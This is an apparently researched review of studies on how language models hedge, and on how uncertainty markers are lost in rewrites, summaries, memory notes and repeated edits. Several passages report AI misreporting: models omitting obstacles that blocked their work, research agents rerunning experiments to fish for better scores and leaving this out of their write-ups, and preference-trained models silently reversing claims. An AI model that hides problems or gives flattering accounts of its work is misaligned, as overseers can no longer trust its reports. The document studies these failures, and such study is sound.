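No step needs the correct answer. The researchers took ten samples for each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult trivia dataset, and skipped the splitting step because nearly all the answers contained a single claim. They trained three models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The better version of the method, in which another model works the hedges into the sentences, raised faithfulness from 0.52 to 0.78 for the larger OLMo2, from 0.53 to 0.79 for the smaller one and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu 3. The larger OLMo2 did about as well on two other trivia datasets, and its accuracy fell by 0.4–3.3 percentage points across the three datasets.

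The trained model's wording can be odd. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley was the director. More than half of its answers on PopQA used "impossible" or "almost impossible", because on most questions its samples rarely agreed. These phrases meant that the model had no good answer, but a reader will probably take "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" as a confident denial. "I don't know" would be more useful in a briefing note and harder to misread.

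In the June 2026 method from Liu and colleagues, the model learns to give a numerical confidence for each sentence of its answer, and another model then rewrites the answer with hedges that match those numbers.

The numerical part uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produces several answers with confidence scores, and training favors answers whose scores are faithful, meaning close to its internal confidence. Smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration and format discourage it from making its scores more faithful at the expense of everything else. The model also has to predict how faithful its scores are. If an answer is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness signal by a number between one and two, which increases with the accuracy of that prediction. The researchers used 2,000 PopQA questions, half with the best match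 between hedging and confidence, according to the model's own ratings, and half with the worst.

They applied this to three sizes of Qwen3 and to Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. Average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama with numerical scores and to 0.82 with hedges in words, and from 0.54 to 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with either. The method of Eikema and colleagues reached 0.66 and 0.67 on the same tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the self-prediction, raised Llama to 0.77 but left Qwen3 at 0.51, so the extra step seems to matter much more for some models than for others.

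Both small models ended up hedging more faithfully than GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they were still wrong much more often. Qwen3 answered 57% of the questions correctly and Llama 41%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who needs a briefing note may well prefer the more accurate model, even though its markers are worse.

The study also used the Brier score to measure how well internal confidence predicted correct answers. The score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25. After training, Qwen3 scored 0.19 and Llama scored 0.26. Training had made Llama's hedges faithfully reflect its internal confidence, but by this measure that confidence was slightly worse than a constant 50%. It may still have been higher for right answers than for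 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues warn that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

### Warnings that models leave out

All of this concerns doubts about claims that appear in the text. A model reporting on a task it has carried out may also omit a problem it detected, so the reader has no marked claim to check.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem on a page titled "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests the models did about as well as their predecessor, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the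 omissions, which suggests that part of the remedy is to tell the model to report obstacles.

The research group Epoch AI found more elaborate omissions when it asked models to do original research. It gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a method for training language models, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

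Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. Both write-ups also said little about the existing work their methods drew on. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

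They also note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A sentence reporting the best score from a set of runs can be accurate, and a checker who looks up the score will confirm it. But she needs to know that the model tried many times and reported the best attempt. Faithful hedging wouldn't supply this, because the model may be quite certain of the score.

The official with the bridge note could meet a milder form of the same problem. Suppose she asks the model to take the cause of the closure from the county's engineering report, but the file won't open and the model uses a news page without telling her. Every sentence in the note may match that page. To find out that the model never read the report, she would have to ask it which files it couldn't open or, better, check the log of what it opened, since its answer could also leave something out.

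## What happens to a marker when a model rewrites or summarizes the text?

Models often change how certain a claim sounds when they reword it, and most of them strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. In tests so far, the share of rewritten claims affected has ranged from a few percent to 75%, depending on the model, the task and how large a change must be to count. Telling a model to preserve certainty helps, but many markers still disappear.

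### Why counting markers isn't enough

In 2024, Kolagar and Zarcone had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education website and a self-help blog, then label the expressions of uncertainty in both versions. It labeled 1,425 in the articles and 632 in the summaries. The summaries averaged 154 words and the articles 654, so the summaries had nearly twice as many such expressions per 100 words. A summary has to leave claims out, and dropping a marker along with its claim doesn't mislead readers about that claim.

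The researchers therefore matched each labeled passage in a summary to the most similar section of the article. Of the labels in the summaries, 67% had a counterpart of the same type in the matched section. The summaries kept 49% of the labels in the matched sections. These figures are rough because GPT-4's labels were about 80% accurate when linguists checked two further articles, and because the categories included phrases such as "I have to go", which have little to do with whether a claim is established. To measure marker loss properly, researchers need to compare the same claim before and after the rewrite.

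### Comparing a sentence with its rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, did this for single sentences. They define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that sound more or less certain than their source. If c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference for one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ is certainty inflation, and a negative δ is certainty deflation. The distortion rate counts every rewrite where δ isn't zero, whether or not the claim is true.

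Nobody can measure c(x) directly, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts, labeled only "Text A" and "Text B". It rated which one presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It rated each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If both ratings favored the same text but differed in strength, the weaker one counted. If they favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

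To check this judge, the researchers recruited 138 people and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. Agreement between people was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human verdict, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. GPT-5.4 mini is therefore a better guide to readers' average verdict than one randomly chosen reader is, though a single reader is a weak guide.

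An earlier check with a simpler scale suggests that some of the measured distortion is noise. The judge identified 99 of 100 rewrites that had been made less certain on purpose, and 91 of 100 that had been made more certain. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and in nine of those it rated the rewrite as more certain.

### What five models did to single sentences

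The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average |
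|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

Gemini changed "may be" to "is" when it paraphrased a scientific sentence about whether the happiness response to having a child is strongest when people first experience it. In the news versions, the models often replaced cautious openings with confident ones. Claude changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini changed it to "Researchers have discovered that". Both replacements look like attributions without naming anyone, and they make the claim sound firmer because people can only discover something that is true.

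Most models inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which inflated and deflated certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the X-ray sentences, Llama deflated more often than it inflated, while GPT-5.4 nano inflated three times as often as it deflated.

Sentences that are already very certain or very uncertain have little room to become more so, so the choice of sentences could produce a lean in either direction. To allow for this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made 50–75% of the least certain sentences more certain, but made only 20–50% of the most certain sentences less certain. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain sentences even more certain.

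Many of these changes were small. Counting only the judge's "clearly" verdicts, the distortion rate in news-style rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Even then, four of the five models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurements with an older kind of program, trained on people's ratings of certainty, and got lower rates of 29–42% for news-style rewriting and 6–13% for paraphrased X-ray sentences. That program is less sensitive to added certainty, so it probably misses some real shifts. Its results also leaned toward inflation in most cases, which makes it less likely that the lean comes from a quirk of GPT-5.4 mini.

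The threshold matters for someone deciding whether to trust a rewrite. Few readers of the bridge note would act differently if "suggests" became "indicates", but readers might well do so if "may have caused" became "caused". Changes as large as the second are much rarer than the headline figures imply.

Larger models did better in some families. On news-style rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. Gemini improved only from 75.3% to 69.5%. The full-size GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1% of sentences, no better overall than the nano version. It inflated 15.1% and deflated about 31%, so its errors mostly went in the opposite direction from nano's. Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences. None of these models is among the newest, and the studies below used even older ones.

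### Whole documents and repeated rewrites

People more often ask a model to rewrite a page than a sentence, so Belem and colleagues also had the five models paraphrase and summarize 500 academic abstracts, and paraphrase and simplify the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the abstract claims that survived the rewrite, and in 2–5% of the sentences from the reports. In the abstracts, inflation was 3 to 11 times as common as deflation. The judge had to find each claim in the new text before comparing its certainty, and the researchers haven't properly checked this version of the judge against human judgments. Still, 15–25% is probably a better guess for a page of ordinary prose than the single-sentence figures, since most pages contain many unhedged claims.

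The researchers also had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, for up to five rounds. With scientific sentences, nearly all the distortion appeared in the first round. With X-ray sentences, inflation generally grew by another 13–20 percentage points after the first round, while deflation hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had inflated 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five.

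One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). In later versions the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". The first change would probably seem harmless, and an editor who checks each draft only against the previous one could approve every step and end up with an unsupported diagnosis. Comparing the final version with the original would be safer. The same risk arises when models pass stored notes to one another.

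The two kinds of text may have behaved differently because the X-ray sentences contained more uncertainty expressions (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54 in the scientific sentences), which left more to weaken after the first round. But the two sets also differed in many other ways, so the cause is unclear.

### Diagnoses in clinical documents

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual diagnoses through longer texts. Their 1,200 documents came from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. In these a program found 9,184 pairs, each made up of a medical condition and the words that showed how sure the writer was of it. In "possible pneumonia", for example, the condition is pneumonia and the cue is "possible". The program sorted the cues into five levels:

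1. Certain absent ("no evidence of").
2. Probable ("likely").
3. Possible ("may represent").
4. Indeterminate ("unclear").
5. Not asserted, only something to check ("rule out").

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, then summarized each document for the next clinician and rewrote it for the patient. With an ordinary prompt, 33–55% of the conditions appeared in the output. Of those, 34–46% kept their original level of certainty, 38–45% lost their cue and became definite statements, and only 1–2% sounded less certain than before.

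Multiplying two of these rates gives the share of statements that come through intact. In Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries, 55.25% of the conditions survived, and 43.32% of those kept their level, so about 24 in every 100 came through intact (0.5525 × 0.4332 = 0.239). The researchers also tried a guarded prompt, which told the model to use only information in the source and included the line "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements." With that prompt, the figure was about 42 in 100 (0.6779 × 0.6251 = 0.424). The same method gives the following figures for the other outcomes.

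| What happened to 100 conditions | Ordinary prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the summary | 45 | 32 |
| Kept at the same level | 24 | 42 |
| Stated as definite | 23 | 17 |
| Moved partway toward certainty | 3 | 3 |
| Made less certain | 1 | 1 |
| Unaccounted for | 4 | 5 |

In the first row, the claim disappeared along with its marker, so this isn't marker loss. Omitting a diagnosis can be dangerous, but nobody will mistake a missing diagnosis for a confirmed one. The third row is the main concern, and the guarded prompt reduced it by only about a quarter. Much of the prompt's benefit came from keeping more conditions in the summary. The prompt also included an instruction to preserve the original level of detail, so the improvement can't all be credited to the line about hedges.

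The last row exists because the published rates for surviving conditions don't add up to 100%. For Claude's ordinary summaries they total 92.25%, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining 7.75%.

The cues have bigger problems. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the pairs and found that the program had extracted 82% correctly. "Possible" and "could be" are listed under both level 3 and level 5. More than a third of the pairs (3,233 of 9,184) are negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express certainty rather than uncertainty. The paper describes how the program recognized a reworded condition in the output, but not how it recognized a reworded cue. If it looked only for the listed cues, it would have missed the negation in "you do not have pneumonia" and might have counted the sentence as a definite diagnosis.

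This could partly explain why these rates are so much higher than those of Belem and colleagues. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. When it simplified single X-ray sentences for patients, the judge found a change of certainty, in either direction, in 20% of them. When it rewrote clinical documents for patients, Du and colleagues counted 45% of the surviving conditions as newly definite. Some gap is expected, because the texts and prompts differed and Du and colleagues looked only at conditions that came with a cue. But 45% probably overestimates how often the model turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one.

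Du and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash understood the cues. When it was shown a short extract and asked directly, it chose the right level 78% of the time. It did best on negations and worst on "possible", which it tended to confuse with neighboring levels. A model that can usually recognize a hedge when asked may still drop it when summarizing. This suggests that having a model compare the markers in the original and the rewrite, as a separate step, might catch some losses. A standard measure of similarity in meaning would be little help, because every set of outputs scored 82–86% on it, including those that had lost most of their cues.

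### Claims that get broader but keep their hedges

A rewrite can also go beyond the evidence while leaving every "may" in place. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes:

- a result about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole category of people
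- a result in the past tense moves into the present
- a description becomes a recommendation

One abstract reported that hip and knee replacement patients given aspirin had more blood clots within 90 days than those given enoxaparin. In its summary, Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. The summary added a hedge, "suggests", but it also turned a result from one group of patients over 90 days into a general claim about the two drugs.

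Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Six of the ten models, but none of the three Claude models, were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to give broad conclusions. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones.

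Medical experts had also summarized the full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the three models tested as for the experts. These experts were specialists writing for other specialists, so they may be more careful than people in general. Press officers, for instance, often exaggerate. In a similar comparison using ordinary science news, Belem and colleagues found certainty distortion in 23.9% of the human-written versions and 44–75% of the models' versions, but the journalists had more context and hadn't received the same instructions.

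A summary of the bridge note could go wrong in the same way. If the engineer said that one bearing "cracked in the cold last week" and the summary said "the bearings may crack in cold weather", a program checking for lost hedges would find only an added one, "may". The department might still order an inspection of every bearing because of the summary.

### Does a low temperature help?

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. The two studies that tested whether this setting prevents certainty inflation got conflicting results.

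Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that distortion rose by 9–20% when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, and that most of the added changes were inflation.

Both results could be right, because one study measured how broad the claims were and the other measured how certain they sounded. The Llama sentence about enoxaparin would count as an error in the first study and quite possibly as deflation in the second. Perhaps the most likely wording is closer to the source in tense and subject but has fewer hedges. However, the studies used different models, and neither applied both measures to the same summaries. Du and colleagues used only temperature 0, so their results can't show how temperature affects markers, although they show that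 models can lose a lot of cues at that setting. There is no good reason to expect a low temperature to help preserve markers.

### Do instructions help?

Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to their prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty in the original. With all three, average distortion on the scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrasing and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

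The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally, so the lean toward inflation remained. Adding the third roughly removed it. That is useful but easy to overrate. If a model inflates 20 claims in 100 and deflates another 20, its text is no more certain overall than the source, but 40 claims have changed. The official who reads an inflated claim about why the bridge closed is still misled, even if the model is too cautious about the cost.

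The guarded prompt in the clinical study also raised the share of surviving conditions that kept their level, by 7–19 percentage points, but the best result was still only 62.5%.

In contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. For DeepSeek, the number of summaries of medical abstracts with such a conclusion rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its number fell from 31 to 24. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

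If asking for accuracy led models to write longer summaries, length could explain part of the effect. A summary counted as broad if it contained even one broad conclusion, so longer summaries had more chances to be counted.

The general instruction "do not hallucinate" did no harm in the tests by Belem and colleagues, so whether an instruction is specific or general doesn't fully explain the results. The different measures may again explain more. A model asked to be accurate might keep its hedges and still write in the present tense about patients in general. For now, the sensible course is to name what should be preserved, as in "keep every 'may', 'according to' and bracketed tag with its claim", and then to check the output, because no prompt in these studies came close to preventing the losses.

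### Why models do this

Journalists and press officers often drop hedges from scientific findings, and models may have learned this habit of the genre from their training text. This fits the jump in distortion when Belem and colleagues asked for news style. It also fits the clinical study, where the models kept cues better in summaries for clinicians, who expect hedged language, than in versions for patients. Four of the five models distorted the X-ray sentences less when simplifying than when paraphrasing, but this is weak evidence about genre because only the simplifying prompt told the model to preserve all the clinical information and add no interpretations. Genre can't be the whole explanation, because models also distort certainty when asked only to paraphrase.

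Cutting a hedge such as "it is possible that" shortens a sentence without changing its subject. Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, but when Belem and colleagues looked only at rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still inflated the certainty of about half of the news-style sentences. This can happen with little change in length because replacing "may be" with "is" saves only one word, and replacing "suggest" with "prove" saves none. Asking for a longer summary might therefore keep some markers but won't keep most of them.

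**Preference training.** Training on people's choices between answers may favor decisive wording, as the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested did. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which tested the same models at different stages of training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the models would accept in one version and reject in the other. They then asked for summaries and measured how much more often a model faithfully reported the claim it would accept than the one it would reject.

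For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, this gap was 4.2 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and 31.2 points after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Direct preference optimization still widened the gap by 11.5 points in a training run without any safety data. The errors also became harder to see. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that only hedged it rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

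This is good evidence that preference training can make a model less faithful to a text that conflicts with the model's own answers. It is weaker evidence about how a model treats an ordinary "may" in a sentence without such a conflict. Testing that would require giving one model the rewriting tasks from Belem and colleagues before and after preference training.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model drops "may" when it thinks the claim is true. Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported each scientific claim and found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between that support and the direction of the distortion. But Zahraei and colleagues found a gap of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points between claims that models accept and claims they reject, in every model they tested with an ordinary prompt.

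The two results can be reconciled because Zahraei and colleagues chose most of their claims, such as health misinformation and false arithmetic, to conflict with what models have learned. On contested political and moral questions, where a model has no settled answer, at least 86.6% of the summaries were faithful. Most findings in scientific papers are narrow and unfamiliar, so a model probably has no settled answer on them either. When a claim does conflict with what a model has learned, the model tends to add doubt, reverse the claim or refuse to summarize it. These responses would not explain why hedges disappear from claims without such a conflict.

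But strong disbelief could matter a great deal for recent events. The news that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro was implausible given training data that ended in 2024. A model trained on such data might have summarized a correct report by writing that officials "claimed" to have captured him, adding an uncertainty marker to a well-established fact. Zahraei and colleagues found that prompts meant to prevent this kind of interference weren't enough.

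Claims may also get broader because of how models rate general statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated scientific conclusions and unqualified general statements more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. A model with this tendency may write "the treatment helps children" instead of "the treatment helped most of the children in the trial", but the ratings don't show that this happens when models write summaries.

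Of these explanations, genre and compression have the most direct support for ordinary hedges, and each accounts for only part of the effect.

### Does this apply to "[unverified]"?

Nearly all of this evidence is about hedges in sentences written by scientists, doctors and journalists. The markers on a model's draft may be tags or placeholders, and none of these studies tested how well a tag like "[unverified]" survives. The closest case is the question mark that doctors put beside a suspected diagnosis. Du and colleagues included it among their cues, but they give survival rates only for all the cues together.

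A tag might well survive better than a hedge. It has a fixed form, so a model can follow an instruction to copy it exactly, and it has no slightly stronger synonym that could replace it. Tags are also much easier to check, because a simple program can count them before and after a rewrite, whereas measuring what happened to "may" took a second model and 129 people.

On the other hand, a tag looks like something left over from editing. A model asked for text "suitable for publication", as in the news-style prompt, might reasonably remove it, as a human copy editor would before going to print. When a model merges two sentences, it also has to put the tag somewhere. If it writes "Corrosion closed the bridge on 9 November [unverified]", the reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the corrosion, the date or both. A model may also treat a placeholder such as "[check date]" as a request and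 fill in a plausible date. All of this would be easy to test.

When a rewrite drops markers at random, the remaining markers are as reliable as before, but more false claims go unmarked. Take the earlier example of 1,000 drafted claims, where the model marked 60 of the 100 false ones and 135 of the 900 true ones. Suppose a rewrite keeps all the claims but strips 40% of the markers at random, roughly the rate at which cues disappeared in the clinical study. Now 117 claims are marked, and 36 of them, still 31%, are false. A checker who has time for only 100 claims and picks marked ones will find about 31 errors, the same as before, and will notice nothing wrong. But a checker who goes through every marked claim will find 36 errors instead of 60, because the other 24 false claims are no longer marked and now look safe.

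In practice, models may not drop uncertainty markers at random. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, models most often inflated the certainty of the least certain sentences. If that holds for drafts, and if the model tends to express the most doubt about its worst errors, the markers a checker most needs will be the first to disappear.

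## What happens when claims pass through stored notes, other models and training data?

Someone who doubts a summary can usually check the original document. This is harder when an assistant has condensed a conversation into stored notes, because later steps use only the notes, and harder still when a developer has trained a model on the text. In most experiments so far, uncertainty markers either disappeared or had less effect than a reader might expect.

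### How an assistant remembers

Many assistants can carry information from one conversation to the next. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the standard design. The system divides past conversation into pieces, and a language model writes short notes of the key facts in each piece. When the user asks something later, the system retrieves the notes most similar to the question and gives them to a model along with the question. If the notes leave out an uncertainty marker, the model that answers doesn't receive it.

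In an example from *NeuSymMS* (2026), a user writes "I just moved to Toronto", and the extracting model stores that the user lives in Toronto, with a confidence of 0.95. The word "just" is lost, so a later reader can't tell when the move took place. A confidence score can record a claim's status outside the sentence, but it helps only if later steps use it.

Suppose the official with the bridge note tells her assistant, "Someone on the residents' forum reckons the repairs will cost £40 million, but I haven't checked." A careful note would keep all of that. But the extracting model is instructed to produce facts, and "Repairs to the Tarrow Bridge will cost £40 million" is shorter and looks more like one. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon's (2026) baseline instruction was to produce "short standalone statements" that "a later agent can rely on". Such a statement has no obvious place for the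 forum or the missing check.

### Do memory products keep the marker?

Kwon gave casual remarks about a colleague's promotion to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and to a simple store that saves every message word for word. By Kwon's count, both products turned the remarks into flat statements every time, and the simple store never did. Mem0 stored one remark, made between a complaint about the coffee machine and a goodbye, as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

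This is weaker evidence about hedges than it sounds, because the remarks Kwon calls hedged were only casual. None included a "probably" or an "I heard". The count treated a note as flat if it contained no attribution word, such as "said" or "according". The word-for-word store begins each message with "user:", which counted as attribution, so its count of flat notes was almost certain to be zero. The products dropped the fact that somebody had said this in passing.

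In a smaller test that used real hedges, Kwon gave a third product, Zep, remarks about 12 people in three forms. Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" remarks as fact for 11 of the 12 people and attributed claims as fact for all 12. It also keeps the original message, so a person could still find the marker there, but a later step that reads only the extracted fact would miss it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that tags can also be lost. Summarizers sometimes drop an "unverified" tag, and memory compressors, which shorten text for storage, often do.

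The extracting model's instructions affect whether uncertainty markers survive. Kwon told it to keep any hedge or attribution and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". A model relying on the resulting notes then made wrong decisions about hearsay 10% of the time instead of 45%, and notes of confident statements stayed confident. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) used invented messages about fictional colleagues, and its title similarly suggests that being explicit, rather than longer, helps a marker survive compression.

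### How a model uses a marked note

An uncertainty marker that reaches a stored note may still not affect the model that reads it. Kwon tested this with models that used the remaining budget in their notes to decide whether to approve an expense, deny it or refer it to a person. The budget figure in the notes was too high. Kwon worded it in seven ways and measured the percentage of requests that each model wrongly approved. About 38% of the requests exceeded the true budget, so a model that approved all of those would score 38%.

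| Wording of the budget figure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| "A user states" | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| From the "system of record" | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| "Probably around" | 33% | 5% | 38% | 38% | 30% |
| "Rumor has it" | 15% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 23% |
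| "A user thinks" | 15% | 33% | 38% | 15% | 38% |
| Recorded but never reconciled | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a source made no difference. The plain statement had already led every model to approve everything that was over budget, so citing the "system of record" couldn't have raised the score. "A user states" could have lowered it but didn't. Hedges worked on only some of the models. The only wording that worked well on all five was the explicit statement that nobody had reconciled the figure.

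Words that mark a claim as hearsay can be especially weak signals of uncertainty. In a second task, models decided whether Alice had the right to use various files and systems. Adding "reportedly" to a claim had the same effect as stating it flatly on four of the five models. In their stated reasons, GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt. Sonnet nearly always noted that the information was unconfirmed but still relied on it.

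Kwon also tried something closer to a tag, adding a remark in brackets after the budget figure that nobody had kept the ledger entries or reconciled the figure. Wrong decisions fell from 67% to 6% for Sonnet, from 67% to 19% for Haiku and from 66% to 34% for Llama. GPT-4o mini stayed at 66%, and Qwen fell only from 66% to 63%, yet very similar wording had stopped both models from approving anything over budget in the first test. The reason is unclear. Both tests were small, so the result may depend on the details of the requests.

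The same kind of tag led some models to refer cases to a person even when the notes were right. In the access task, the models decided every case correctly when the notes were correct and untagged. With the tag, they referred between 0% (Qwen) and 74% (Haiku) of the cases. A stronger instruction not to trust the note prevented nearly all the wrong decisions, but it also led every model to refer every case where the note was right.

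Kwon counts these referrals as failures, which seems a little harsh. An unverified note doesn't show whether it is correct, and a careful clerk might make the same referral. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how many of the notes are wrong and how much harm a wrong decision does.

The dilemma disappeared when Kwon gave three models a staff directory to check the notes against. They made the right decision every time without referring anything. But the directory was always right, and the models were told it was authoritative. A reader couldn't check the briefing note's £40 million against the budget paper in this way, because the two documents share a source.

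Other researchers have also found that labels only modestly affect how models use what they read. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) attached reliability labels to corrupted search results and told models to consider the labels. Every model adopted the results less often when they were labeled "Low" than when they were labeled "High", but the difference was small, 78.0% against 83.4% in one comparison. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two models answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor described to them as right 0% of the time. Such a predictor's answer must be wrong, but both models still shifted toward it.

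Kwon worked alone, built all of these scenarios by hand, and in many of them tested at most a few dozen decisions per model. The percentages apply to particular models in those scenarios and don't measure how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use. Newer models may do better. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested only on the access task, wrongly acted on hearsay in 5% of decisions, compared with 27–54% for the five main models.

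### Notes that go out of date

A note can also become wrong when the facts change. Kwon built conversations in which someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, a role she later lost. When the conversation mentioned the change, both mem0 and LangMem updated the note, and none of the 16 decisions made by a model using it was wrong. When the conversation didn't mention the change, both kept the old note, and the model was wrong in 69% of decisions with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

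The original remark was true and nobody had a reason to hedge it, so no uncertainty marker was lost, but the note needed a date. LangMem's note recorded that Alice was promoted "last week", which stops being true within days. Mem0 worked out and stored an approximate date, which is better, but the model still made nearly as many wrong decisions.

Memory products may also fail to act on corrections that they do receive. *D-Mem* (2026) explains that products like mem0 compare each new fact with similar existing notes, and a model then chooses whether to add, update or delete a note or change nothing. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, found that most of them updated notes poorly. *MemReader* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that on the same benchmark mem0 made 25.5% of the required updates correctly and missed 74%, while another system, MemOS, made 62% correctly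 and missed 37%.

Kwon's products handled corrections much better than that, probably because the conversations were short and the corrections were plain. If the official later tells her assistant, in a longer conversation, that the repairs will cost £14 million, she shouldn't assume that the £40 million note is gone.

### Long editing jobs

People also give a model a whole document and ask for one edit after another. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much these documents change in ways nobody requested.

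The researchers paired each edit with its reverse. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers ran ten such pairs in a row, 20 edits in all, with 19 models and documents from 52 fields.

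By the end, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, as measured by the researchers' similarity scores. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

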